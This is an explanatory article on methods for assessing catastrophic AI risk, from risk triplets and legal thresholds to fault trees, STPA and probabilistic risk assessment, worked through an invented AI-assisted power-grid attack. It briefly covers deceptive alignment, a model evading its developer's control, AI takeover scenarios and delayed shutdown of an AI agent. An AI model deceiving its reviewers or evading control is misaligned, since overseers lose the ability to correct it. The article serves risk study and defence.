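# Risk assessment methods for catastrophic AI harms

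## What does an assessment of catastrophic AI risk measure?

Catastrophic AI risk assessment is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause or worsen a large disaster, how likely such a disaster is, whom it would hurt and how badly. AI developers assess these risks before they release new models, governments use the assessments to plan for emergencies, and a small research field works on the methods. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to estimate risks to society by "state of the art" methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the code does not define the term, and that researchers have not agreed on a definition either.

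The basic ideas are much older than current AI systems. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen.

### The three questions, answered for a power cut

Suppose that a criminal group uses an AI model to break into the computers that control a region's electricity, and switches the power off. An analyst would list several versions of this event and answer the three questions for each. (All numbers for the power cut, here and further on, are invented.)

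| What can happen | Chance per year | Deaths | Chance per year of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One city loses power for a few hours | 4% | 2 | 5.1% |
| The region loses power for two days | 1% | 100 | 1.1% |
| The region loses power for three weeks | 0.1% | 5,000 | 0.1% |

Kaplan and Garrick treat each row as a triplet: a scenario, its probability and its consequence. They define risk as the whole set of rows. The last column is the running total of the probabilities from the bottom row up, assuming that at most one of these events happens in a year. Plotting that column against the number of deaths gives a "risk curve".

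Many engineers prefer a single number. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* gives the common formula, probability multiplied by damage, which yields units such as euros per year. For the power cut, the sum is 0.08 + 1 + 5, or about 6 deaths a year. This is the expected harm, the yearly average with each outcome weighted by its probability. It is useful for comparing two safety measures, but it doesn't describe any actual year. In about 95 years out of 100 nobody dies, and more than four fifths of the total comes from an event with one chance in a thousand. Kaplan and Garrick rejected "probability times consequence" as a definition because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent small accident. The total is also sensitive to errors in the bottom row's probability. If the analyst has set that probability too low by a factor of ten, the true total is 51 deaths a year instead of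 6, while the same mistake in the top row would add less than one death a year.

### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and harm

A hazard is a source of possible harm. Kaplan and Garrick's example is the ocean, which is the same hazard for everyone who crosses it, though the risk is great in a rowboat and small on a liner. In the power cut, the hazard is the model's ability to find and exploit flaws in the software that runs the grid. A hazard could also be a failure in how an AI system behaves, such as the electricity company's own AI agent shutting down a substation by mistake.

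Exposure means the people, assets and systems that the hazard can reach. Here these are the substations with controls on a network, and the homes, hospitals and water pumps that draw power from them. *Exposure* (2017), from the United Nations disaster office (UNDRR), defines the term by location, as the people and assets in areas prone to the hazard. That definition suits floods, but for a cyberattack, connections matter more than distance. In both cases, there is no risk where nothing is exposed, which PreventionWeb's *Exposure* explains using the example of typhoons. A substation with hand-operated switches and no network link is therefore safe from this hazard, however capable the model becomes.

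Vulnerability is how badly the hazard would hurt those exposed if it reached them. If two hospitals lose power, one with six hours of generator fuel is more vulnerable than one with enough for a week. UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017) attributes such differences to physical, social, economic and environmental conditions. Security engineers, however, use "vulnerability" to mean a flaw in software, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 AI experts, uses it to mean exposure and sensitivity to harm taken together.

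Harm is the damage that results, in a stated unit such as deaths or dollars.

People attacked power grids before AI models could help them, so the table still does not isolate what AI adds. Suppose that without the model, the two-day power cut would have had a yearly chance of 0.6%. This is the baseline, the risk without the AI system under assessment. The uplift is the increase that the system causes, which here is 0.4 percentage points, or 0.4 of the 1 expected death a year. Uplift can come from more attacks, a higher success rate or greater damage per attack. An analyst who leaves out the baseline blames AI for attacks that would have happened anyway. The uplift also depends on which baseline the analyst chooses. If criminals could get the same help from a rival company's model, the uplift from this one system may be close to zero while the uplift from AI as a whole is large.

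### How large is a catastrophe?

"Catastrophic" refers to the most severe risks, but people set the threshold at very different points. California's SB 53, a law of September 2025, covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The archive copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to the damage or loss of property worth over $1 billion. Summaries tend to omit the injuries. For example, the comparison table in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's briefing, lists only "50+ deaths".

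The numbers are only part of the test. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
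- evade the control of its developer or user.

The two-day power cut, with 100 deaths, easily passes the numerical threshold. But if the criminals chose the target, read the model's suggestions and entered the commands themselves, then humans supervised the attack throughout, and on a plain reading it falls outside the cyberattack clause. The clause on expert-level help does not apply either, since it covers only four kinds of weapons, and hacking is not one of them. The same 100 deaths would count if an AI agent had carried out the attack alone. So the legal definition leaves out much of what an analyst of AI-assisted attacks would want to include.

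The legislature also excluded information that anyone can get in substantially similar form from a public source "other than a foundation model" (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). This exclusion works like an unusual baseline, because the comparison is with a world that has no foundation models. A developer therefore cannot use the exclusion by showing that a competitor's foundation model provides similar information.

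New York's original law set a higher threshold for deaths than California's, at 100 or more, and the same $1 billion threshold for damage. New York has since adopted California's definition, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The Illinois definition is virtually identical to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

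Researchers often use a far higher threshold. On the five-level scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts, "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. One to 99 casualties counted as "substantial", the middle level. An attack that killed 60 people could therefore be a catastrophe under Californian law but rank two levels below one in the survey. After a pilot, the researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks on their list already cost more than that every year. As a result, a loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any level on the scale. Saeri and colleagues also mention an earlier forecasting tournament that defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths.

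The definitions also differ in which harms they add together. Experts in the survey judged the total harm from each type of risk over five years, including damage to privacy and democratic institutions, so a long run of separate frauds could in principle reach the top level. Under SB 53, the harm must come from a single incident, so small frauds can't add up to a catastrophe. For the invented power cut, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1.1% with California's casualty figure and zero with the survey's figure for deaths. Readers therefore need to know the threshold, the period and which causes count to interpret a "probability of catastrophe".

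### Why a capability evaluation is not a risk assessment

Most published measurements cover only the hazard. A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, for example by scoring the share of hacking exercises it solves. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that public attempts to estimate AI risk consisted largely of such tests. They object that a capability is a source of risk, so its score is an input to a risk model and cannot be the result.

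Suppose the model in the power-cut example solves 80% of its hacking exercises. That score doesn't measure how many groups want to attack a grid, whether they would use this model, whether the electricity company's network resembles the exercises, or whether its engineers can restore the power by hand within the hour. Two regions could therefore face the same model, with the same 80% score, and very different risks. In one, attackers make 20 attempts a year and one in 100 succeeds, which averages one successful attack every five years. In the other, they make two attempts a year and one in 1,000 succeeds, which averages one every 500 years. The score could even rise while the risk falls, if the companies' engineers used the model to find and repair flaws faster than criminals exploited them.

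A score can also mislead about the capability itself. Touzet and colleagues note that performance on one benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) may reflect several abilities at once. Capability tests are still useful, although high scores are much less conclusive than clear failures. If a model clearly cannot perform a necessary step, its uplift at that step is small, whatever the attackers intend.

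### Missing knowledge and chance

Every probability in the power-cut table mixes uncertainty from chance with uncertainty from missing knowledge, which is called *epistemic* uncertainty. Even someone who knows that a coin is fair cannot predict the next toss, because of chance. If the coin may be bent, there is also epistemic uncertainty, because nobody yet knows how often it lands heads. A thousand tosses would remove most of the epistemic uncertainty but none of the uncertainty from chance.

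Kaplan and Garrick use different words for the two. "Frequency" is how often something would happen over many repetitions, and "probability" is a degree of belief. An analyst can then assign a probability to each possible frequency. For the power cut, she might believe that between one in 1,000 and one in 10 attacks would succeed, with one in 100 most plausible. The width of that range reflects her uncertainty about the frequency, while whether a particular attack succeeds is a matter of chance. The single risk curve then becomes a family of curves, and the analyst can say, for instance, that she is 90% confident that disasters of a given size happen no more often than a certain curve indicates.

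Most of the uncertainty in AI risk estimates comes from missing knowledge. Touzet and colleagues give three reasons: there is little historical data, outside researchers usually lack access to a model's internal parameters, and an automated training process sets those parameters, so even the developer has no blueprint of how the system works. An estimate of "1% a year" given without a range could be well measured, or it could be the middle of a guess that runs from 0.01% to 10%.

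When evidence is thin, the probabilities people assign depend mostly on what they assumed beforehand. This makes it hard to accept Kaplan and Garrick's belief that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same probabilities. Their treatment of scenarios that nobody has thought of has a similar problem. Critics of nuclear risk studies had complained that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a row called "other" to the list and estimating its probability with Bayes' theorem, using as evidence the fact that nothing in that row has happened yet. Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a belief in light of evidence.

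A long record without a catastrophe is stronger evidence of safety than a short one. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to calculate the difference, starts by treating every frequency of catastrophe as equally plausible. It puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next year at about 0.1% after 1,000 years of operation without one, and at 20% after three. An industry with many similar reactors can accumulate a thousand reactor-years. But AI developers replace their leading models within months, and a clean record for last year's model is weak evidence about a more capable successor.

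### Building pathways and estimating them

Touzet and colleagues divide risk modelling into two parts. Scenario building describes the risk pathway, which is the chain of events from one hazard to one harm. In the power cut example, the group obtains the model, the model finds a flaw, the group enters the control network and shuts down substations, the engineers fail to restore the supply, and patients who depend on electrical equipment die. Risk estimation then assigns a likelihood and a severity to the steps, using numbers where the data allow and broad categories otherwise. An official needs these estimates to decide whether to spend money on network security or on hospital generators, and needs the pathway to see which dangers the analyst forgot.

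A risk estimate also depends on whose losses it counts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares two international standards. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which may be a gain or a loss. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. The paper gives priority to Guide 51 for frontier AI. That seems right for catastrophes, because a developer could meet all its own objectives while people outside the company are harmed.

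Many of the techniques come from nuclear power and aviation, where engineers had to estimate the chance of accidents that had rarely or never happened. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, is the model for this work. Its analysts broke a reactor disaster down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined the results. This approach is useful because meltdowns are too rare to count, while parts such as pumps and valves fail often enough to provide data. Touzet and colleagues credit risk modelling with part of the safety gains in these industries. However, Kaplan and Garrick record that an official review criticised the Reactor Safety Study, the first big attempt, mainly for the uncertainty of its risk curves.

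Classical risk assessment suits AI less well than it suits nuclear reactors. Jackson and colleagues explain that it requires analysts to identify possible failures in advance. This is difficult for a language model because it works in open-ended settings, its reasoning is opaque, and it can fail in ways that hide the error. It also lacks parts like valves, whose failure rates engineers have measured over decades. Deliberate attacks are another difficulty, because a criminal who finds one route into the power grid closed will try another, and the analyst's probabilities for the first route will no longer reflect the danger.

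## How do analysts trace the ways an AI system could cause a disaster?

Analysts mostly use diagrams that engineers developed in other industries to trace how an AI system could cause a disaster. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, surveyed risk assessment techniques for developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They started with an international standard that lists such techniques, added popular ones from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and selected ten.

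Koessler and Schuett excluded techniques that engineers had developed for hardware reliability. They also thought fault trees and event trees might be too simple on their own, since an AI catastrophe would involve economic and political events as well as broken components. Barrett and Baum had applied both kinds of tree in 2017 to a scenario in which a superintelligent AI takes over. Koessler and Schuett rated bow-tie diagrams "recommended" and gave system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) the weaker rating "encouraged". They warned that all ten techniques together would not be sufficient, and that companies also needed tests for dangerous capabilities. But they saw no reason for AI companies to skip methods that a risk professional in any other industry would find obvious.

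### Fault trees

To build a fault tree, an analyst writes the disaster at the top and works backwards, asking what would have to happen for it to occur. She joins the causes with an AND gate if all of them must happen, or an OR gate if any one would be enough. She then repeats the question for each cause until she reaches events simple enough that she can estimate their probabilities.

Here is a small fault tree for the two-day power cut, with invented numbers. The criminals have two ways to get in, each with a yearly probability, and each later probability assumes that they have reached that step.

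- The region loses power for two days (AND)
  - The criminals get into the electricity company's office network (OR)
    - through a software flaw that the AI model found: 12%
    - with a password that an employee gave away: 15%
  - They cross into the network that controls the substations: 40%
  - The operators fail to lock them out before they open the switches: 50%
  - The company cannot restore power the same day (OR)
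    - because it has too few crews to close the switches by hand: 12%
    - because the attack damaged equipment: 9%

The analyst then looks for the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events sufficient to cause the disaster. This tree has four, each consisting of one way in, the crossing into the control network, the failed lockout and one obstacle to restoring power. Because the crossing appears in all four, completely separating the two networks would block every route in the tree, including the two that don't involve the AI model. Touzet and colleagues recommend using cut sets to decide which pathways to quantify and defend first.

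The analyst can also use the tree to calculate the probability of the power cut. She multiplies probabilities at an AND gate, and at an OR gate she adds them and subtracts the chance that both events happen. The chance that the criminals get in is 12% + 15% − 1.8%, or about 25%, and the chance that restoration fails is about 20%. Multiplying 25% by 40%, 50% and 20% gives about 1% a year. If she deletes the flaw that the AI model found from the tree, the result drops to 0.6%, the baseline for this power cut.

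This multiplication is valid only if the events are independent or each number already accounts for the events before it. Attackers are good at creating connections that the analyst did not expect. If the same criminals also disabled the phone system that dispatches the repair crews, the chance of failed restoration might rise from 20% to 80%, making the yearly chance of the disaster 4%. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, where attackers learn from their first 100 failures before they write message 101. An analyst who treats the attempts as independent will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

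A more basic assumption is that the analyst has thought of every route. Paté-Cornell acknowledges this in a report for the Hoover Institution, where she bases quantitative risk analysis on "a complete set of known failure scenarios", or at least of classes of scenarios. The tree above leaves out the possibility that the criminals bribe a technician, which has the same effect on the total as giving that route a probability of zero.

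*Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a forum post, uses the history of nuclear power to argue that even an incomplete fault tree is easier to correct than an opinion. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission partially rejected the findings of the Reactor Safety Study in 1979, but because the study's assumptions were explicit, reviewers could dispute particular data sources and modelling choices. Similarly, an outsider who sees the power-cut tree can point out that bribery is missing. That is a good reason to draw and publish the tree, though doing so doesn't make the 1% estimate correct.

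### Event trees and bow-tie diagrams

An event tree works forwards from an initiating event chosen by the analyst, who then considers each defence in turn, drawing one branch where it holds and another where it fails. Suppose the initiating event is that the criminals reach the control network, which has about a 10% chance each year on the numbers above.

| Do the operators lock them out in time? | Can the crews restore power the same day? | Outcome | Chance per year |
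|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not needed | No power cut | 5% |
| No | Yes | Power cut of a few hours | 4% |
| No | No | Power cut of two days | 1% |

The event tree shows the near misses and smaller accidents that a fault tree for the two-day power cut leaves out. Analysts often combine the two, using a fault tree to work out how likely each defence in the event tree is to fail. For example, an OR gate gave the 20% chance that restoration fails.

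Touzet and colleagues sketch an event tree for AI that begins when a developer releases, without sufficient safeguards, a model that can create convincing phishing schemes. The later branches depend on whether criminals adapt the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attack compromises critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to widespread failure of the power grid.

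To build an event tree, an analyst has to know which event starts the sequence, which defences matter and in what order they come into play. The tree also treats each defence as either holding or failing, but a real defence might partly work. For example, operators might lock criminals out of half of a power grid's substations. Some AI risks may also have no clear starting event. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) sets event trees aside partly because people might lose control of AI systems gradually.

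A bow-tie diagram combines a fault tree and an event tree. The critical event is in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. In the power cut example, the critical event could again be the criminals reaching the control network. The analyst then draws safety measures as barriers across the lines that connect the causes and consequences to the event. The barriers on the left prevent the event, such as the AI developer's safeguards against hacking requests, prompt software updates and the separation of the networks. Those on the right limit the damage, such as repair crews and fuel for hospital generators.

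Koessler and Schuett recommended bow-ties because they are simple and focus attention on controls. They also help assign responsibility, since the AI developer, the electricity company and the hospitals can each find their own barriers in the diagram. However, a bow-tie can make a system look better defended than it is, because three barriers that depend on the same AI monitoring agent may all fail together. It also shares the main weakness of both trees, since analysts cannot place barriers on a path they did not identify.

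### Failure mode analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists every part of the system, then records how each part could fail, what would cause the failure and what effect it would have. An extended version, FMECA, also ranks the failures, commonly by scoring each one for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection and multiplying the three scores.

Suppose the electricity company uses an AI agent to summarise alarms for its operators. One failure mode is that the agent leaves out an alarm about an intruder. On invented scales from 1 to 10, the analyst scores this 8 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 9 for difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores to get 216. A dead backup battery at a substation scores 6, 4 and 2, for a product of 48, so she would work on the agent first.

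The battery's likelihood score can come from maintenance records, but the agent's score is much harder to justify. Touzet and colleagues illustrate FMECA with a worse case, "deceptive alignment", in which training rewards a model for outputs that trick its human reviewers. They rate the severity as catastrophic, the likelihood as "low but non-zero" and the chance of detection as extremely low. This is a sensible way to flag the problem, but nobody has measured the likelihood.

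Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that the difficulty is more than a shortage of data. FMEA and fault trees come from hardware engineering, where parts fail at random and engineers know the failure rates. Software failures are systematic, meaning they come from the design, so every copy has the same flaw until someone changes the design. If two independent pumps each fail one time in 100, both fail one time in 10,000. But if two copies of the same AI agent misread a certain kind of alarm, the second copy provides no protection. For a machine-learning model, there is also no blueprint of how it works and no list of parts to check one by one.

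Khlaaf proposes specifying the conditions in which an AI system should work properly and assessing the risk of each intended use separately. Developers of self-driving cars already specify such conditions, for example a highway in clear weather, and call them an "operational design domain". Without similar limits, she considers the risk of general-purpose models impossible to evaluate in practice, because they have too many applications. She points out that aviation regulators certify particular aircraft designs and have no procedure for certifying vehicles in general.

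This works well for the electricity company's alarm agent, which has a defined job, known inputs and a small group of users. It is much less helpful for the criminals' AI model, or for catastrophic misuse in general, because people who misuse a model are unlikely to keep to the conditions its developer specified.

### Unsafe commands and missing feedback

STPA is based on the idea that harm happens when people and machines fail to keep a system within safe limits, which can occur even if every component works. Engineers use it in aviation, rail, defence and the car industry.

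The analysis has four steps. The analyst first names the losses she wants to prevent, in this case deaths during a power cut, and the states of the system that could lead to them. (STPA specialists call such a state a "hazard", which is a different use of the word.) She then draws the control structure, a map of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. In the electricity company, an AI agent sends alarms to the security team, the security team can disconnect the control network from the outside world, and the operators send commands to the substations.

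In the third step she goes through the commands one by one and looks for ways in which each could be unsafe. For the command to disconnect the control network, she might find these:

- The security team doesn't give the command, although criminals are inside the network.
- It gives the command after a false alarm, and the operators can't see the state of the substations during a storm.
- It gives the command too late, after the criminals have opened the switches.
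- It reconnects the network too soon, before it has removed the criminals.

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) explain that a full entry of this kind includes the controller, the command, how the command is unsafe, the circumstances and the dangerous state that could result.

The last step is to find out why it might happen. Suppose the AI agent detects an intruder at 2 a.m. and puts the alarm in a queue, which an employee reads at 8 a.m. The employee needs a manager's approval to disconnect the network, but the manager has seen false alarms all month and decides to wait. The region loses power even though the agent, the queue and the approval rule all worked as designed, so an analyst who listed only component failures would miss this scenario.

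AI companies do not seem to use anything this systematic. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that their published safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but describe no systematic method for finding hazards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 14% for risk modelling. The company had published a scoring table for risks without explaining how it arrived at the scores. The reviewers wanted it to trace causal pathways to harm in measurable steps.

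Mylius tried STPA on a published, hypothetical case of an AI agent working inside an AI company. He found several ways each command could be unsafe and traced four of them to their causes. Some causes were technical, such as a bug in a safeguard combined with a lack of feedback to confirm that it had worked. Others were human or organisational. Commercial pressure could delay a shutdown, security staff could lack the authority to insist on one, and the designers could wrongly assume that nobody would manipulate a human reviewer.

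Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss, but he does not claim that only STPA could find them. The evidence is fairly modest. He compared his findings with an existing safety argument for the same case, which was a sketch and not meant to be exhaustive, and no second team analysed the case with another method. His study shows that STPA produces plausible and useful findings, but not how many of them a good workshop would also have produced.

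The best evidence on how much work STPA takes comes from outside AI safety. In a pilot at Google on the reliability of its services, two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and Google says that catching them early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius proposes a similar trial in AI companies. One or two people would analyse a single threat, compare the results with those of the company's current methods and record the time spent. He also expects language models to do part of the work, because STPA divides it into small, well-defined tasks.

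Carlucci and colleagues have since applied STPA to a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. One hazard they found was that an order to shut down an AI agent could arrive too late to prevent harm, either because the decision procedure was slow or because a warning sat in a queue. They acknowledge that different analysts using the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They also declined to rank their findings, because the developers have not published the necessary operational data.

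STPA therefore does not produce the probabilities for a risk table. Mylius argues in its defence that expert judgement without numbers may be the most appropriate method where data are sparse and the potential harm is severe. This is reasonable if the aim is to repair weaknesses, but less satisfactory for an official who must choose between two expensive repairs.

Mylius stresses that STPA does not presuppose how things will go wrong. This is an advantage over a fault tree, but the analyst still has to list the controllers, commands and feedback, and decide where the system ends. An electricity company can do this for its own staff and machines. The developer of a general-purpose model can map its own organisation, but it cannot map those of all its customers, and criminals who misuse the model are not part of anyone's control structure.

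### Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI

The most ambitious attempt to adapt the older methods comes from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a nonprofit project. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) want to estimate risks numerically, as the nuclear industry does, without requiring a complete list of failures. They accept that nobody could write such a list for advanced AI, and compare the task to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. Instead, they give assessors a structured catalogue of possible hazards to sample from. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one, so they choose breadth over depth.

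The catalogue has four categories, shown here with examples from the power cut:

- Capabilities are what the system can do, such as finding flaws in software.
- Domain knowledge is what it knows about a field, such as how substations communicate.
- Affordances are the connections and tools it has, such as internet access or permission to run code.
- Impact domains are the places where harm occurs, such as people's health, the electricity supply or the natural environment.

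Each category divides into increasingly specific entries, down to individual hazards. These hazards are only examples, and assessors must add others that suit their system.

One way analysts find scenarios is to imagine a single aspect of the system at its highest plausible level while holding everything else fixed. For example, they might ask what new attacks would be possible if the model knew as much about substations as it plausibly could. They also consider both competence and incompetence, since a model could cause a power cut by hacking skilfully, and the electricity company's own agent could cause one by misreading a sensor. More thorough assessments also examine pairs of aspects, because knowledge of substations is more dangerous in a system that can run code.

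The assessors then trace the pathways in both directions. They work forwards from the ability to find software flaws to the intrusion, the open switches and the deaths. They also start from a long power cut and work backwards, asking what could stop the crews from restoring power. They might discover that a faulty AI scheduling tool could send the crews to the wrong places, a route they would probably have missed if they had started from hacking. The framework also lists ways harm can spread or grow along a pathway. One is correlation, which would apply if many electricity companies used the same flawed software.

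To estimate the probability of a scenario, the assessors break it into steps. Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified formula with three factors:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose, again with invented numbers, there is an 80% chance that the model can find a suitable flaw. If it can, there is a 15% chance that criminals use it to enter the office network during the year. If they do, there is a 4% chance that a two-day power cut follows. The 4% is the product of the 40%, 50% and 20% for the later steps of the fault tree. Multiplying 80%, 15% and 4% gives 0.48%, or about one chance in 200 a year.

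This figure is slightly higher than the uplift of 0.4 percentage points, because in some years the criminals would have succeeded with a stolen password anyway. The formula has no term for the baseline, so assessors who want to know what the AI system adds must estimate the baseline separately.

The assessors choose one of nine likelihood bands, numbered 0 to 8, because an exact probability for an unprecedented event would be false precision. Most bands cover a factor of ten. Level 6, for example, runs from one in 1,000 to one in 100. Level 0 covers odds below one in a trillion, and the published table has no level for odds between one in a trillion and one in 100 million. The six severity levels cover several kinds of damage, and the thresholds for deaths are as follows.

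| Severity level | Name | Deaths, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marginal but non-trivial | 1 |
| 2 | Tragic | 20 |
| 3 | Severe | 700 |
| 4 | Devastating | 40,000 |
| 5 | Extreme | 3.5 million |
| 6 | Globally catastrophic | 500 million |

The thresholds above level 1 are rounded products of successive Fibonacci numbers: 21, 21 × 34, 21 × 34 × 55, and so on. Wisakanto and colleagues wanted a scale whose steps widen, because harm from AI could cascade through society. They chose the starting point for convenience, so the boundaries aren't based on accident data. California's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured falls within level 2 if all of them die. The million deaths that counted as "catastrophic" in the survey of AI experts would only be level 4.

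A fixed table then converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. The power cut has likelihood level 6 and its 100 deaths put it at severity level 2, so its risk level is 4. The wide bands make agreement easier, since two assessors who estimate 0.2% and 0.8% get the same result. But the same pair of levels also covers risks from a one-in-1,000 chance of 20 deaths to a one-in-100 chance of almost 700, which is a range of 0.02 to 7 expected deaths a year. A safeguard that halved the chance of this power cut would leave its risk level unchanged.

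Analysts record the results in a risk report card, which shows the highest risk level overall and for each group of capabilities, knowledge, affordances and impact domains. The card also lists the scenarios under six broad headings, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. It comes with a grid that counts the scenarios at each combination of likelihood and severity, and a log of the reasoning behind every estimate. When team members disagree, they compare their assumptions and then use the highest estimate that remains.

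Taking the maximum keeps a severe risk from being hidden by an average, but it also means the report card doesn't measure total risk. Twenty scenarios at level 4 produce the same overall level as one, and you can see the difference only in the grid. Because a team keeps its highest estimate, its results will also tend to be too high if its members' errors are random. That may be a sensible precaution for safety decisions, but it makes the levels harder to interpret as best estimates.

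Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge many of the method's limits. The estimates are subjective and may not be reproducible, a thorough assessment takes substantial resources, and outside assessors may lack access to the system. They also concede that the method can't fully address dangers nobody has imagined. Assessors may even focus too much on the catalogue's examples and overlook unusual risks, although the catalogue is meant to make such oversights less likely.

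No trial of the method on a real AI system appears to have been published. Its spreadsheet tool is an early version from November 2024, which the project's page, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, still lists as "alpha". Wisakanto and colleagues describe it as undergoing initial user testing. They give no risk levels for any actual model, but they report that experts in high-risk industries liked the step-by-step treatment of complex scenarios and the explicit record of uncertainty, and asked for exercises to calibrate assessors before they begin. Jackson and colleagues call the approach "robust and defensible", but for now they can only be judging its design. An obvious test would be to have several teams assess the same model separately and see whether they reach similar risk levels.

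## How do exposure and vulnerability affect the damage?

A fault tree can show how criminals might cut off a region's electricity, but the number of deaths also depends on how many people lose power and how well they can manage without it. Disaster researchers have worked on this problem since the 1970s, mostly for floods, storms and earthquakes. Before then, many people thought of disasters as accidents of nature. According to the anthropologist Faas (2016), that view lost support because disasters were so much worse in developing countries that chance could hardly account for the difference. In 1976 the geographers Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner published a landmark article that called for taking the "naturalness" out of natural disasters. On this view, an earthquake is a hazard that becomes a disaster when it hits crowded housing that cannot withstand it.

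### The equation and its units

In July 1979 the United Nations Disaster Relief Co-ordinator's office (UNDRO) invited experts to Geneva, partly to settle the vocabulary. UNDRO's own publications had used "vulnerability" for the whole risk of a disaster, while a UNESCO scientist used it for the share of a property's value that an earthquake would destroy. UNDRO's *Report of Expert Group* (1979) proposed definitions close to the UNESCO scientist's, and these combine into a simple equation:

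risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The multiplication gives a meaningful result only if each factor has the right unit.

- Hazard is the probability that a damaging event occurs in a given area within a given period, such as 2% a year.
- Exposure, which the experts called "elements at risk", is the number of people or the value of the property in that area.
- Vulnerability is the share of those people or of that value that the event would destroy, from 0 for no damage to 1 for total loss.

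The product is then a number of deaths, or a sum of money, per year.

Suppose that two regions each have a 2% chance per year of a long winter power cut from an AI-assisted attack. (All numbers for the two regions, here and further on, are invented.)

| | Chance per year | People exposed | Share killed if it happens | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 2% | 4 million | 0.05% | 2,000 | 40 |
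| Region B | 2% | 1 million | 0.4% | 4,000 | 80 |

Region B has a quarter of Region A's population but twice the risk, because a power cut there kills eight times as large a share of the people. The uplift is also twice as large in Region B. If the yearly chance would be 1.2% without the model, the model adds 0.8 percentage points in both regions, which comes to 16 expected deaths a year in Region A and 32 in Region B.

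The equation can also help an official compare safety measures, since the region with the larger risk is not always the better place to spend money. Moving 100,000 people to a separate, secure grid would prevent 1 expected death a year in Region A and 8 in Region B. A measure that lowered the death rate by 0.01 percentage points, such as a public information campaign, would prevent 8 in Region A and only 2 in Region B, because it would reach four times as many people in Region A.

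Vulnerability is an average, so it can hide differences between events and between people. The 0.4% for Region B might combine a 1.5% chance of a power cut that kills 0.1% of the population with a 0.5% chance of a longer one that kills 1.3%. The longer one would then account for 65 of the 80 expected deaths. An annex to UNDRO's report estimates the damage separately for each strength of event, weights it by the probability and adds up the results. Region B might also have 10,000 patients who depend on electrical equipment at home. If 30% of them died, they would make up 3,000 of the 4,000 deaths, and giving them batteries would do far more good than the regional average suggests.

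Researchers already had much of this information for natural hazards in 1979. UNDRO's report describes a computer model that divided the 48 contiguous American states into about 85,000 squares and recorded the people and houses in each. Researchers laid simulated storms and earthquakes over this map to estimate the losses, and their flood estimates helped the government and insurers design a national flood insurance programme. A comparable map for cyberattacks would have to show which power companies run the same software and who depends on them, information that a census doesn't record.

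### Capacity and response

The three-factor model leaves out what people do to protect themselves. UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015) defined disaster risk as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The same UN office, now called UNDRR, added capacity in its official definition, *Disaster risk* (2017). Capacity means the strengths and resources that a society has for managing disasters. Some researchers also add response, which is what people actually do when a disaster comes.

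Nathaniel Cooke, in an introduction to disaster research on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a shooting to explain the five factors. The bullet is the hazard, and standing in its path is the exposure. The victim is vulnerable because the body needs its blood and organs. The body also has some capacity to heal. The response is first aid, which might save the victim or make the wound worse. Cooke warns against treating the factors as an equation to plug numbers into, because they overlap.

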